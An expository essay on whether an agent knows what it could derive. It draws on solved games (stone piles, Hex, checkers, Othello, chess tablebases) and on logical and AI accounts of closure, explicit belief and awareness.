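# Explicit and derivable knowledge, and whether a system that could compute an answer has learned it

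## What the rules of a game settle and what players hold

Philosophers have long asked whether people already know the things they could work out but haven't, and whether they learn anything by working them out. Logicians and computer scientists have since taken up the same question, which applies to computers as well. It comes up whenever someone has to judge what a student, an expert or a program has learned. Board games are a common example because their rules fit on a page, but the consequences of those rules can be too many for any computer to work out.

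The AI researcher Kurt Konolige illustrated the problem with a dialogue in *Belief and Incompleteness*. Two computer programs are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and the second says it does. The first replies that the second must then also know whether White, who moves first, can force a win. After some thought, the second agrees, and they call off the game because there is no reason to play.

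Neither program could report which side wins, so there is a mistake in their reasoning. Konolige traces it to an assumption built into both programs, which logicians call logical omniscience, that an agent knows all the consequences of what it believes. The programs correctly infer that the rules alone determine whether White has a forced win, because chess is a finite game, and someone with unlimited time could work out the answer from them. But the programs also conclude that anyone who knows the rules knows the answer, even though no computer that Konolige could foresee would get through all the moves and replies.

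It is hard to say which consequences of a game's rules a player knows. Someone who has learned the rules of chess surely knows that White cannot castle on the first move, even if she has never thought about it. A checkmate in two moves also follows from the rules, but most players need a little longer to find it, and a checkmate in twelve may take an evening. When should an agent that could in principle compute an answer be said to know it? The same question arises for learning, because Dietterich defines learning as an increase in knowledge in the survey *Machine Learning*. Under that definition, what counts as learning depends on what counts as knowing.

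An answer is *derivable* for an agent if it follows logically from what the agent already has, whether or not the agent has worked it out. It is *explicit* if the agent has stored it or already concluded it, and so doesn't need to derive it. The *deductive closure* of a set of facts is those facts together with everything that follows logically from them. The answer that Konolige's programs lacked is in the deductive closure of the rules of chess. *Search* means examining possible moves and replies, or other steps, before giving an answer.

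### Twenty-one stones

Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, open with a game small enough to understand completely. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

You can analyse the game by backward induction, working from the end to the beginning. If it is your turn and the pile is empty, your opponent has just taken the last stone and you have lost. With one, two or three stones left, you take them all and win. With four left, you lose against good play, since whatever you take leaves one, two or three. With five, six or seven, you win by taking just enough to leave four. With eight, you lose against good play, because every move leaves five, six or seven. The pattern continues, so the losing piles are the multiples of four. Twenty-one is not a multiple of four, so the player who starts can win, but only by taking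 one stone and leaving 20. Taking two or three would leave 19 or 18, and her opponent could win from either.

Now suppose that three people have to make that first move. The first, the searcher, knows only the rules, so she plays out every line in her head. There are 223,317 complete games from a pile of 21, of which 121,415 start with a player taking one stone, 66,012 with two and 35,890 with three. After comparing them all, she takes one stone.

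The table-holder has a list of 21 results, one for each size of pile, and reads off the last entry. Sorted by winning move, the list looks like this:

| Stones in the pile | Result for the player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 | win | take one |
| 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 | win | take two |
| 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 | win | take three |
| 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | loss | none |

The player with the rule has a single sentence to work from, "leave a multiple of four". With 21 stones, she divides by four, gets a remainder of one, and takes one stone.

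Someone watching the game could not tell the three players apart, except perhaps by the searcher's pauses. The differences show when the game changes. If the pile starts at 100 stones, the table-holder has no entry to read, the searcher faces about 1.8 × 10^26 complete games, and the rule-holder sees at once that the player who moves first is in a lost position. In another version, which Ferguson also works through, the pile stays at 21 but players may take one, three or four stones. The lost piles are now those that leave a remainder of zero or two when divided by seven. Twenty-one is one of them, so the first player has no winning move, yet the table and the rule both still give taking one stone as the right move. Only the searcher, who stored just how the game works, gets the right result without having to discard anything.

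All three players could derive the first move, since all three had the rules of the game, but by the strict definition it was explicit only for the table-holder. The rule-holder may never have thought about a pile of 21 before, and she still had to divide 21 by four. It seems pedantic to deny that she knew the move before anyone asked. Yet if a short calculation does not count against her, it is not obvious why a long one should count against the searcher, particularly if the searcher is a laptop that gets through the 223,317 games faster than a person can do the division.

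The searcher can also do much less work than the large number suggests, because all those games pass through the same 22 pile sizes, counting the empty pile. If she works upwards and writes down the result for each size the first time she establishes it, she completes the table in only 21 short steps. If she then sorts the table by winning move, as above, she can read the rule off the rows. She receives no fact that the game's rules did not already imply, but she finishes with a table and a rule that she did not have at the start.

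### Why chess has an answer

The same reasoning, with draws allowed, gives Zermelo's theorem, named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published on chess in 1913. In chess, this means that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The theorem covers any game between two opponents with finitely many positions, no hidden information and no element of chance.

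To sketch the proof, we first label every checkmate "lost", meaning lost for the player whose turn it is. We then label a position "won" if the player to move can reach a "lost" one, since that hands the loss to the opponent, and "lost" if the player to move has legal moves and all of them lead to "won" positions. We repeat both steps until a round produces no new labels, which must happen because the number of positions is finite. Any position still unlabelled is a draw. The player to move there cannot reach a "lost" position, or we would have labelled the position "won". Unless the game has already ended there in stalemate, she has a move that avoids every "won" position, or we would have labelled the position "lost". So she can move to another unlabelled position, her opponent can do the same, and neither ever has to lose. The starting position of chess, like every other, is therefore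 won, lost or drawn.

This is a modern proof, and Zermelo's own argument was different. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated his paper into English and found no backward induction in it. He treated the three-way result as a side issue and mostly wanted to know how long a player in a winning position needs to win. He claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions, because a longer win would pass through some position twice, and White could have played the first time as he did the second. Dénes Kőnig, a Hungarian mathematician, pointed out that this assumed Black would also behave the same way both times. László Kalmár filled this gap in the argument in a paper of 1928/29, and his summary contains the clear three-way statement that is now named after Zermelo.

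Zermelo asked whether the value of a position could be determined, "or at least defined", in an objective mathematical way, even where there are too many continuations to analyse in practice. He showed only that it could be defined. He ended by noting that the value of the starting position was still open, and added that chess would lose its character as a game if an exact answer were found. Konolige's programs likewise treat an exact answer as a reason to stop playing, but they wrongly treat that answer as already found.

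The labelling procedure is a complete method for finding it and can be written in a few lines of code, but the procedure has to visit every position. The pile game has 22 positions. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) puts the number for chess between 10^40 and 10^50.

### Who wins, and how

People who solve games by computer distinguish three grades of solution. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when they know the result of perfect play from the start but have no strategy that achieves it. It is *weakly solved* when they also have such a strategy from the starting position. It is *strongly solved* when they have the result of every position that can arise, so a player can find a best move in any of them.

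In the pile game, "the player who starts can win" is an ultra-weak solution. "Take one, then make sure that each pair of turns removes four stones" is a weak solution. It wins every game from 21 stones, but it does not help a player who takes over on her turn with 18 stones left. The full table is a strong solution.

Hex is the standard example of the lowest grade. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join his own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. The mathematician John Nash showed that the first player can always win. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) gives the proof in steps. Hex cannot end in a draw, because a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one side, so by Zermelo's theorem one player must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could put his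 opening stone anywhere, ignore it, and use the second player's strategy himself. If the strategy called for the cell he had already filled, he could play anywhere else. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so he would win. But the players cannot both have a winning strategy, so the first player must be the one who has it.

Someone who has followed this *strategy-stealing* argument can say with certainty who wins Hex on a board of any size, but still not know where to put her first stone. The argument for *Chomp* is even shorter. Players take turns biting a rectangular chocolate bar, each bite removing one square and everything above it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned square at the bottom left loses. Suppose the first player takes only the top right square. If that move doesn't win, his opponent has a winning reply. Any bite also removes the top right square, so the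 first player could have opened with that reply and left the same position. He therefore has a winning first move on any bar larger than one square, but the argument doesn't show which move it is. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) presents both proofs as examples of this gap between knowing who wins and knowing how to win.

The rules of Hex settle far more than players know. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026) calls Nash's theorem "as elegant as it is unsatisfying", and explicit winning strategies are still known only for relatively small boards. Programs have found every winning first move on boards up to nine by nine and some on ten by ten, but the traditional board is eleven by eleven. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory.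 Computer scientists don't expect to find a method that stays fast as the board grows.

Two answers can follow from the same rules, and a person can have one of them explicitly, with a proof, while the other stays out of reach. Someone who has read Nash's argument that the first player in Hex has a winning strategy could still lose on the eleven-by-eleven board to a talented beginner who has never heard of the argument. Whether that reader "knows the answer" to Hex depends on whether the question is which player can force a win or how to do it.

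### Checkers and Othello

In 2007, Schaeffer and colleagues announced a weak solution to checkers, the result of a project Schaeffer began in 1989. With perfect play, the game is a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The team worked backwards from the end of the game until they had the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. They compressed these 39 trillion positions into a 237-gigabyte database, then searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions in it. The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, about one in every five million possible. So few can be enough because proving that one side can avoid losing requires only one good move for that side at each turn, along with an answer to every reply by the opponent.

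The finished program stores part of the solution and computes the rest. The team kept only the top of the proof, about ten million positions, because the whole proof would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a user follows a line past the stored part, the program searches again, for roughly two minutes, until it reaches the database, so its perfect reply in such a position was never on the disk. Most people would still say that the program "has" the solution to checkers. The proof also leaves out some things that a good player would care about. If the opponent blunders, the proof need not contain the winning continuation, because the team only had to prove a draw.

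Schaeffer and colleagues sum up the method in the sentence "Deep search implicitly uncovers knowledge." The views in later sections differ on whether the search uncovered existing knowledge or created new knowledge. Grandmasters complicate the question further, because for decades they had believed, correctly but without proof, that checkers was a draw.

Othello followed when *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that perfect play on the standard eight-by-eight board is also a draw, as strong human players had predicted. Othello has about 10^28 possible positions, and the computation examined about 1.5 × 10^18 of them. Takizawa reduced the problem to some 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and used a modified version of Edax, an existing Othello program, to resolve each one. His perfect player is split in the same way as the one for checkers. A script looks up moves in the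 table of results while more than 36 squares are empty, and then Edax finds the remaining moves by searching.

Takizawa places the result "just above the criteria for weakly solving". His software never loses, but it may only draw against an opponent who has blundered. He proposed a new grade, semi-strong, for software that always makes the best move, including after the opponent's mistakes. This grade doesn't require results for positions that neither side would reach by always making the best move. He left achieving it on the full board to future work. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) reports achieving it for a six-by-six board on a single workstation.

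### How far chess has come

Chess is unsolved even in the weakest sense, since nobody has proved whether the starting position is a win or a draw under perfect play. The strategy-stealing argument doesn't work for chess because an extra move can make a position worse. Programs such as AlphaZero became far better at chess than any human without establishing the result of perfect play.

Chess players do have a strong solution for the end of the game. A *tablebase* is a stored table giving the exact result of every position in a class of endgames. Programs build tablebases with the labelling procedure above, starting from checkmates and working backwards one step at a time. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the first free set for all endings with up to seven pieces, kings included. There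 are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and about 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, nearly a hundred times as many. The game begins with 32 pieces.

The eight-piece tables are only partly done. In February 2026, Lichess' article *Op1* announced tables for the endings in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. This restriction makes the work manageable because neither pawn can promote unless a capture comes first. The tables hold about 5.0 × 10^14 positions and fill 63 tebibytes (about 69 trillion bytes). They cover 1.3 per cent of all legal eight-piece positions, but roughly half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in play. Lichess does not expect the full eight-piece tables soon.

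One position in the new tables shows how long an answer can be derivable without anyone knowing it. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had only one move on move 66 that held the draw, bishop to h1. This followed from rules both players had learned as children, but analysts took about thirty years to establish it convincingly. The first tool able to resolve the position, a program called FinalGen that appeared in 2012, had to compute the answer from scratch. Now anybody can look it up on a phone.

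### Four views

Writers on knowledge disagree about how to describe such cases. Some hold that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it has been given, so Konolige's two programs do, in principle, know whether White can force a win. Others count only explicit answers, so that of the three stone players, only the table-holder knew the first move before she was asked. A third group counts whatever the agent can work out with the time and memory it actually has. The rule-holder passes this test, and so does the searcher if she is quick enough. Still others doubt that the question has a single answer, since the searcher might know her move well enough for a game by post but not for one against the clock.

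## The view that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows

Some people hold that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. On their view, all three players of the stone game knew the winning first move before anyone asked, because it follows from the rules they had learned. This extends to every case a way of speaking that is common in everyday life. Someone whose car has broken down might say that a friend will fix it because he knows about cars, even though she has no idea how he will find the fault and he may never have seen one like it. She credits him with the answer because he has the knowledge to reach it.

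### Predicting behaviour from knowledge and goals

The computer scientist Allen Newell gave the view its best-known form in 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers describe computers at several levels, including circuits, logic gates and programs, and at each level they can ignore most of what happens below. A programmer can do her job without understanding the circuits. Newell's *The Knowledge Level* proposed a further level above the program, the *knowledge level*, at which an observer describes a system only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. The observer then predicts the system's behaviour from a single law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

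Newell defined knowledge by its role in these predictions, as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. He did not identify it with anything in the agent's memory, and he used a chess position to explain why. There are endless questions one could ask about a position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether she could if the bishop moved first. An observer who doesn't know how a player thinks cannot say in advance which of these questions the player will be able to answer. The observer can only credit the player with whatever the observer could find out from the position.

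Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, made an axiom of the assumption that an agent knows the deductive closure of the facts it knows, meaning those facts and everything that follows from them by deduction.

He used an old puzzle from AI research to show what the axiom is for. A monkey is in a room with a chair and some bananas, which hang from the ceiling out of reach. The monkey wants to eat the bananas. It knows that it can push the chair, climb on it, and grasp and eat bananas, and that it could reach these ones from the chair. By the axiom, the monkey then also knows that it will get the bananas if it pushes the chair under them, climbs up and grasps them. By the principle of rationality, this is one of the things it might do.

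The axiom lets an observer predict what the monkey will do without finding out whether it has put the separate facts together, which would require knowing something about how its mind works. Her prediction is the same whether the monkey remembers the whole plan, works it out on the spot or follows a routine without thinking. She can even make it about a robot that nobody has built yet, which is why Dietterich recommends the knowledge level for specifying what a system should do.

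The prediction is weak because the monkey may have other ways to get the bananas. Newell accepted that an observer might know all of an agent's goals and beliefs and still be unable to predict what it will do. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must direct her lover to one of two doors. He will find a tiger behind one door or the princess's beautiful rival, whom he will have to marry, behind the other. The princess's knowledge does not determine which door she will choose.

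### Knowledge as a set of possible worlds

Logicians reached the same view from a different starting point. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka analysed knowledge by the possibilities it rules out. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, uses the weather as an example. A person who hasn't looked outside has to allow for both rain and dry weather. When she sees the rain through her window, she rules out dry weather.

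Logicians usually call these situations *possible worlds*. On Hintikka's definition, an agent knows that p if p is true in every world that is possible for all she knows. Closure follows from this definition. Suppose she knows p, and q follows logically from p. Then p is true in every world she allows for, and q is true in every world where p is true. So q is also true in every world she allows for, which means she knows q. The argument holds however long the derivation of q is, and whether or not she has ever attempted it.

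Textbooks usually divide this result into two principles. If Kp stands for "the agent knows that p", the first is the *K axiom*:

K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq)

Under the K axiom, if an agent knows p and knows that p implies q, then she knows q. The axiom holds because q is true in any world where both p and "p implies q" are true. Under the *necessitation rule*, the agent knows every theorem, because a theorem is true in all possible worlds and therefore in all the worlds she allows for. Together, the two principles give closure. If q follows from p, then "p implies q" is a theorem, so the agent knows it by necessitation, and by the K axiom she knows q if she knows p.

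One odd result of the necessitation rule is that everyone knows of every prime number that it is prime. The rule also goes further than Konolige's programs did. By Zermelo's theorem, the rules of chess determine the result of perfect play. The statement that these rules lead to that result is a theorem, so under the necessitation rule every agent knows it, including those who have never heard of chess.

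Philosophers also discuss a much weaker principle with a similar name. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly defines knowledge closure as the claim that if you know P, and you believe Q because P implies it, then you also know Q. This covers a stone player who has worked out the winning move and believes the result. Someone could accept this principle and still deny that Konolige's programs know which side wins at chess, since neither program has formed a belief about which side wins.

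### Why designers of computer systems accept closure

Closure causes much less trouble in the study of distributed systems, in which several computers or programs work together by exchanging messages. Each computer or program is called a process, and everything it holds at a given moment is its local state. In *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), Fagin, Halpern and Vardi define knowledge so that a process knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the whole system in which that process has the same local state as it has now. This is Hintikka's definition, with the states of a system in place of possible worlds.

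In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may be down, and Bob receives it. He now knows that the line is up, because he couldn't be in his present state if it were down. Alice doesn't know this, because she would be in the same state if the message had been lost. Alice and Bob could be simple circuits that cannot draw conclusions. The designer draws the conclusions and ascribes the knowledge to the circuits. Fagin and colleagues call this an external notion of knowledge, and note that a process cannot use it to answer questions.

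A designer can accept closure here because she is asking what information Bob's state carries. If Bob should reply only when the line is up, she needs to show that his state contains enough information to tell whether it is up. She can work through the logic once, before the system runs, and give Bob a simple rule such as "reply to every greeting". Bob couldn't derive the answer himself, but he only has to follow the rule.

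This notion of knowledge depends on what a machine retains. If Bob's local state later returns to what it would have been without the message, he no longer knows that the message arrived. Fagin and colleagues point out that an agent that never forgets will in general need unlimited memory, so assuming perfect memory is also an idealisation. A designer can therefore use their definition to represent limited storage, but not to represent how hard it would be for Bob to work something out from the information he still has.

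### A program that gets faster and learns nothing

Newell's address did not cover learning, so Dietterich tried to describe some existing learning programs at the knowledge level. One was LEX, a program from the early 1980s for symbolic integration, which means finding a formula for an integral. LEX started with the standard operations, such as integration by parts and moving constants outside the integral. It systematically tried sequences of these operations, shortest first, until one solved the problem. Given enough time and memory, it could solve any problem that those operations can solve.

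LEX then learned from practice. After solving a problem, it checked which steps in its search had led to the solution. It used both the useful and the useless steps to form rules about when each operation was worth trying. It might learn, for example, to save integration by parts for products in which one factor is a transcendental function, such as a sine or an exponential. As it gained more rules, LEX wasted fewer steps and solved problems faster.

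None of this changed what LEX knew at the knowledge level. LEX knew the operations from the beginning, so by the closure axiom it already knew the solution to every problem it could ever solve. Practice changed only how quickly it found those solutions. Dietterich compares LEX after practice to a new implementation of the same program. In his 1990 survey, he calls this kind of improvement *speed-up learning*, which makes answers faster to reach without adding facts that the system could not already derive. The stone player who fills in her table of 21 results from the rules is also doing speed-up learning.

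Dietterich contrasted LEX with MRS, a database that can draw conclusions from the facts it holds. A user tells MRS that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. MRS can then answer that Socrates is mortal, but it can't answer whether Homer is. Once the user adds that Homer is a man, MRS can answer that Homer is mortal too. By the closure axiom, it knew this as soon as it received the new fact, even if nobody asked. Dietterich admits that people don't usually think of such databases as learning systems, but on his analysis MRS has learned something and LEX has not.

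His third case, AQ11, produces general rules from examples. Suppose it receives descriptions of three objects: a small red square that is pretty, a big black circle that is pretty, and a small black circle that is not. It might conclude that everything big or red is pretty. This doesn't follow from the examples, which fit the rule "everything big or square is pretty" just as well. A small black square is pretty under the second rule but not the first. So AQ11's conclusion is outside the deductive closure of what it received.

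AQ11 could have deduced its conclusion if it already knew that either everything big or red is pretty, or everything big or black is. The small black circle would rule out the second option, leaving the first. Dietterich rejects this as a general defense of the closure view. In one well-known application, AQ11 received descriptions of 290 diseased soybean plants and produced rules for diagnosing 15 diseases. To treat those rules as deductions, we would have to say that AQ11 knew something about soybeans before it saw any examples, which Dietterich calls absurd.

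A preference for general rules with as few alternatives as possible guides AQ11. This preference concerns how a rule is written and has nothing to do with soybeans. Dietterich conjectured, without proof, that no single set of background beliefs could replace such preferences in every subject. His colleague Benjamin Grosof had found an exception. If a program can choose only from a finite list of rules, an observer can credit it with the belief that one of them is right, and the examples then eliminate the others by deduction.

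Dietterich drew on these cases to define a test for learning. An observer compares what follows from a system's knowledge at two times. The system has learned at the knowledge level if its knowledge still settles every question it settled before, and at least one more. The answers can change, so a system may correct its mistakes, but merely swapping one piece of knowledge for another does not count as learning. The test and the three programs give the following classification, with the names from the 1990 survey and the original names in brackets.

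| Kind of learning | Example | Where the improvement comes from | Does the system know more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up learning (symbol level learning) | LEX | quicker use of what it already has | no |
| Learning by being told (deductive knowledge level learning) | MRS | new facts from outside | yes |
| Inductive learning (nondeductive knowledge level learning) | AQ11 | conclusions that go beyond the facts | yes |

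Dietterich noticed that the test is easy to pass. He imagined a program that generates random strings of bits and tries to read each one as a sentence of logic. If a string can be read that way and doesn't contradict the program's existing beliefs, the program adds it to them. This program passes the test even though it receives nothing from outside and has no evidence for what it adds, while LEX fails.

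The 1990 survey describes Leslie Valiant's stricter standard for inductive learning. A program must consider enough examples to guarantee, with high probability, that its conclusion is approximately correct. This excludes the random program, because a lucky guess no longer counts, but it doesn't change the verdict on LEX.

### The grandmaster problem

Dietterich's 1986 paper describes an ideal chess player who knows the rules and therefore knows which moves win from every position. Ordinary people who are told the rules play badly, so the prediction that they would play perfectly "fails totally". The axiom that agents know whatever follows from what they know also puts grandmasters in the same class as LEX, because after years of study they would know nothing they didn't know when they first learned how the pieces move. Dietterich calls this "very unsatisfying".

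He responded by dividing the grandmaster into two systems. One knows the rules and could in principle search the whole game. The other is a large store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions. The store grows as she studies, so the second system learns at the knowledge level even though the grandmaster as a whole does not. LEX can be divided in the same way, into a part that solves problems and a part that collects rules for solving them.

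This gives a sensible answer about the grandmaster, but it loses some of the appeal of the knowledge level, which was supposed to let an observer describe a system without looking inside it. The observer now has to look inside to find the boundary between the two parts, and whether the system has learned depends on where she draws it.

The definition Dietterich prefers in the 1990 survey still puts no limit on the time or memory an agent may need to derive a fact. He acknowledges the "unfortunate consequence" that a program with the rules of chess would also know the optimal strategy. The survey mentions explicit belief as an alternative, under which LEX would count as learning.

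### What the idealisation leaves out

Newell knew that people don't know everything that follows from what they know. He defended closure as an approximation, and thought philosophers had been too quick to abandon it because of counterexamples, which are easy to find. It predicts poorly whether someone remembers a telephone number she has just looked up, or what she knows about new axioms after a few minutes' study. But it predicts well that she can find her own bedroom, or add up a column of figures if she knows arithmetic. Where the approximation fails, an observer can move down to the level of the program and describe how the agent searches for an answer.

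This is a reasonable defence where the agent needs only a short derivation. But a knowledge-level description does not distinguish short derivations from long ones. The sum of a column of figures follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as the result of perfect play follows from the rules of chess. To tell which of the two predictions to trust, an observer needs to know how much the agent can compute, which is the kind of detail the knowledge level was meant to let her ignore.

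Hintikka originally defended closure as a standard for what people can reasonably say. Someone who knows the rules of the stone game might say that she doesn't know whether the first player can win from 21. If someone then took her through the argument about multiples of four, it would be irrational for her to keep saying so. Hintikka called statements like hers indefensible. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected that the word was misleading, because the statement may well have been true when she made it.

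Jago argues that the defence fails however we interpret it. If a statement is indefensible only if the speaker would accept an argument against it, the standard doesn't cover all the consequences of what she knows. Some arguments, such as the full proof that checkers is a draw, are too long for anyone to follow. If any valid proof counts, whether or not anyone could follow it, then "indefensible" means only that a proof exists, which gives us no reason to say that the speaker knows the conclusion.

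By 1975, Hintikka had changed his position and accepted that a person can know one thing without knowing what follows from it. He added worlds to his model that seem possible but contain hidden contradictions. A chess player could then allow for a world in which White has a forced win and another in which Black has one, even though at most one of them is consistent with the rules. Once a model includes such worlds, the proof of closure no longer works. The change also allows for mathematical discoveries. As Jago says, mathematicians surely learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although on the original definition the proof ruled out nothing they still considered possible.

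In 1991, the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked what the assumption of logical omniscience idealises. A physicist who ignores friction can still describe a ball rolling down a slope, and can add friction back later, but a theorist who assumes that an agent already knows every consequence of what it knows leaves the agent nothing to work out. Stalnaker concluded that we cannot make sense of computation as something such an agent does. This doesn't matter to the designer of a distributed system, who isn't trying to describe how her machines reason, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a chess player gains by thinking about a move.

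### Premises that an agent doesn't yet believe

Another reply accepts the closure axiom but questions how many programs are like LEX. It concerns explanation-based learning, in which a program uses its general theory of a subject to explain a single example, then stores a rule that covers every case with the same explanation. Critics had pointed out that the rule already follows from the theory. The example might lead the program to a useful rule, but in principle the program could have derived that rule without it. If so, explanation-based learning is only a kind of speed-up learning.

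Rosenbloom and Aasman, in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* (1990), reply that this is true only if the program fully believes its theory beforehand. Imagine a program that can put together the claims "dolphins are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", but believes that dolphins are fish. Someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The program can explain this by supposing that dolphins are mammals. It could have constructed the same explanation before it heard about Fred, but it would have had little reason to believe it. The example gives it a reason, so the program gains a new belief.

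They tested the idea in Soar, a general problem-solving program that Newell had helped develop. Soar had to learn what makes an object "good" from its mobility, shape and size. At the start, it could generate every possible definition but believed none of them. They gave it two good examples, a large square on wheels and a large ellipse on tracks, and one bad example, a large stationary rectangle. Soar concluded that good objects are mobile and can be any shape, but left open whether they had to be large. A third good example, a small circle on wheels, then showed that size didn't matter.

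So a program that can generate a statement may not know it, and may still have something to learn about it. This is compatible with Dietterich's axiom, which covers only what follows from facts the agent already knows. The fact that Fred is warm-blooded came from outside the program, and it doesn't prove that dolphins are mammals, so the program also had to go beyond the facts. Rosenbloom and Aasman themselves classify what Soar did with its examples as inductive learning. The reply does not work for chess, however, because beginners have no doubts about how the pieces move. Practice cannot make them believe the rules more firmly, so on the closure view their progress is still only speed-up learning.

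## The view that an agent knows only what it has stored or concluded

On the closure view, a grandmaster knows no more about chess than she did on the day she learned the rules. People who find this unacceptable often go to the other extreme and count only explicit answers as knowledge, meaning those an agent has stored or already worked out. One reason to do so, which Parikh (2007) points to in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, is that knowing something requires believing it, and people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A student who has learned the axioms of arithmetic has never heard of most of the theorems, so she doesn't believe them and can't know them.

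An agent can know an answer explicitly without having it in mind at the time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* describes Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Philosophers call her belief occurrent while it is at the front of her mind and standing when it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that only a few beliefs can be at the front of anyone's mind at once. If standing beliefs didn't count towards what an agent knows, a chess grandmaster would know no chess while asleep, and people who are awake would know only a few things at a time.

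### Implicit and explicit belief

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted an account of belief that would suit knowledge bases, which are programs that store facts and use them to answer questions. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), he complained that nobody had adequately described the kind of belief involved, and he distinguished two kinds. An agent explicitly believes what it actively holds to be true, and implicitly believes whatever follows from that. By these definitions, the database MRS implicitly believed that Socrates was mortal before anyone asked.

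Implicit belief is closed under deduction, so the possible-worlds definition suits it. Jago mentions this as one way to make sense of Hintikka's logic, which would then describe the knowledge implicit in what people know. To define explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with *situations*. Unlike a possible world, which settles every question consistently, a situation may leave a question open or support both a statement and its denial. An agent explicitly believes a statement if every situation it allows for supports that statement.

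Explicit belief is then not closed under implication. Suppose the only situation an agent allows for supports both p and not-p, and leaves q open. "p implies q" means "not-p or q", which the situation supports because it supports not-p. So the agent explicitly believes both p and that p implies q, but does not explicitly believe q.

This is an odd description of someone who hasn't finished a calculation. A beginner at the stone game hasn't done the arithmetic, but she doesn't suspect that the rules both hold and fail to hold. Levesque's logic also attributes to agents some beliefs that they have surely never formed. Under one of the closure conditions Jago lists, anyone who knows p must also know "p or q", whatever q is. Levesque's explicit belief still meets this condition, because any situation that supports p also supports "p or q".

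### Adding awareness

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern found a further problem with Levesque's logic. An agent can fail to believe a logical truth only if it has never considered some of the basic statements in it. Once the agent has considered them all, it believes every truth of propositional logic built from them, however long.

Fagin and Halpern (1988), in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, dealt with this by giving each agent a list of the statements it is aware of. An agent explicitly believes a statement if it implicitly believes it and the statement is on the list. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, write the same definition for knowledge:

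Xp ↔ (Kp ∧ Ap)

Here Kp means that p is true in every world the agent considers possible, Ap means that the agent is aware of p, and Xp means that the agent explicitly knows p.

The beginner again has 21 stones in front of her. Suppose we put a statement on her list only if she has stored it or worked out whether it is true.

| Statement | True in every world she allows for? | On her list? | Explicitly known? |
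|---|---|---|---|
| The rules of the game are such-and-such | yes | yes | yes |
| If those are the rules, taking one stone from 21 wins | yes | no | no |
| Taking one stone from 21 wins | yes | no | no |

She explicitly knows the first statement but not the third, which follows from it. Working out the move only adds to her list of explicitly known statements. It rules out no possible worlds, because she never allowed for one in which the rules hold and the move loses. If learning means gaining explicit knowledge, she has learned something, and so had LEX, the program that got faster at finding integrals.

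A designer can restore some closure by placing conditions on the list. Suppose an agent who is aware of "p implies q" is always aware of p and of q. Then an agent who explicitly knows both p and "p implies q" also explicitly knows q, so the K axiom holds for explicit knowledge. This condition would be reasonable for a program that always evaluates the parts of a formula before the whole. The condition doesn't make the beginner omniscient, because the conditional in the second row isn't on her list either.

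Halpern and Rêgo mention two possible meanings of "aware." An agent might be aware of a statement if it can compute within a certain time whether the statement is true, or if it is familiar with all the basic statements in it. Economists usually prefer something like the second meaning. *Awareness* (Schipper 2014) gives the example of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the share price, but has never thought of a possible innovation that would add $20. A potential buyer is aware of the innovation but has never thought of the lawsuit.

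The beginner at the stone game understands what it would mean for taking one stone to win, and a chess player understands what it would mean for White to have a forced win. If understanding were enough for awareness, both would explicitly know the answer as soon as they knew the rules. The logic separates knowing the rules from knowing the answer only if "aware" already means something like "has worked out". Schipper questions whether someone who can think about each basic statement can always think about a complicated combination of them, but the winning move from 21 stones is not complicated to think about.

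Fagin and Halpern placed no restrictions on the list in general, so it can contain "p and q" without containing "q and p". Schipper suggests that this could help describe people who read a page of search results from the top and stop at the first good one. But without restrictions, the logic doesn't explain how a statement gets onto the list, which we would need to know to say when a player has learned a move.

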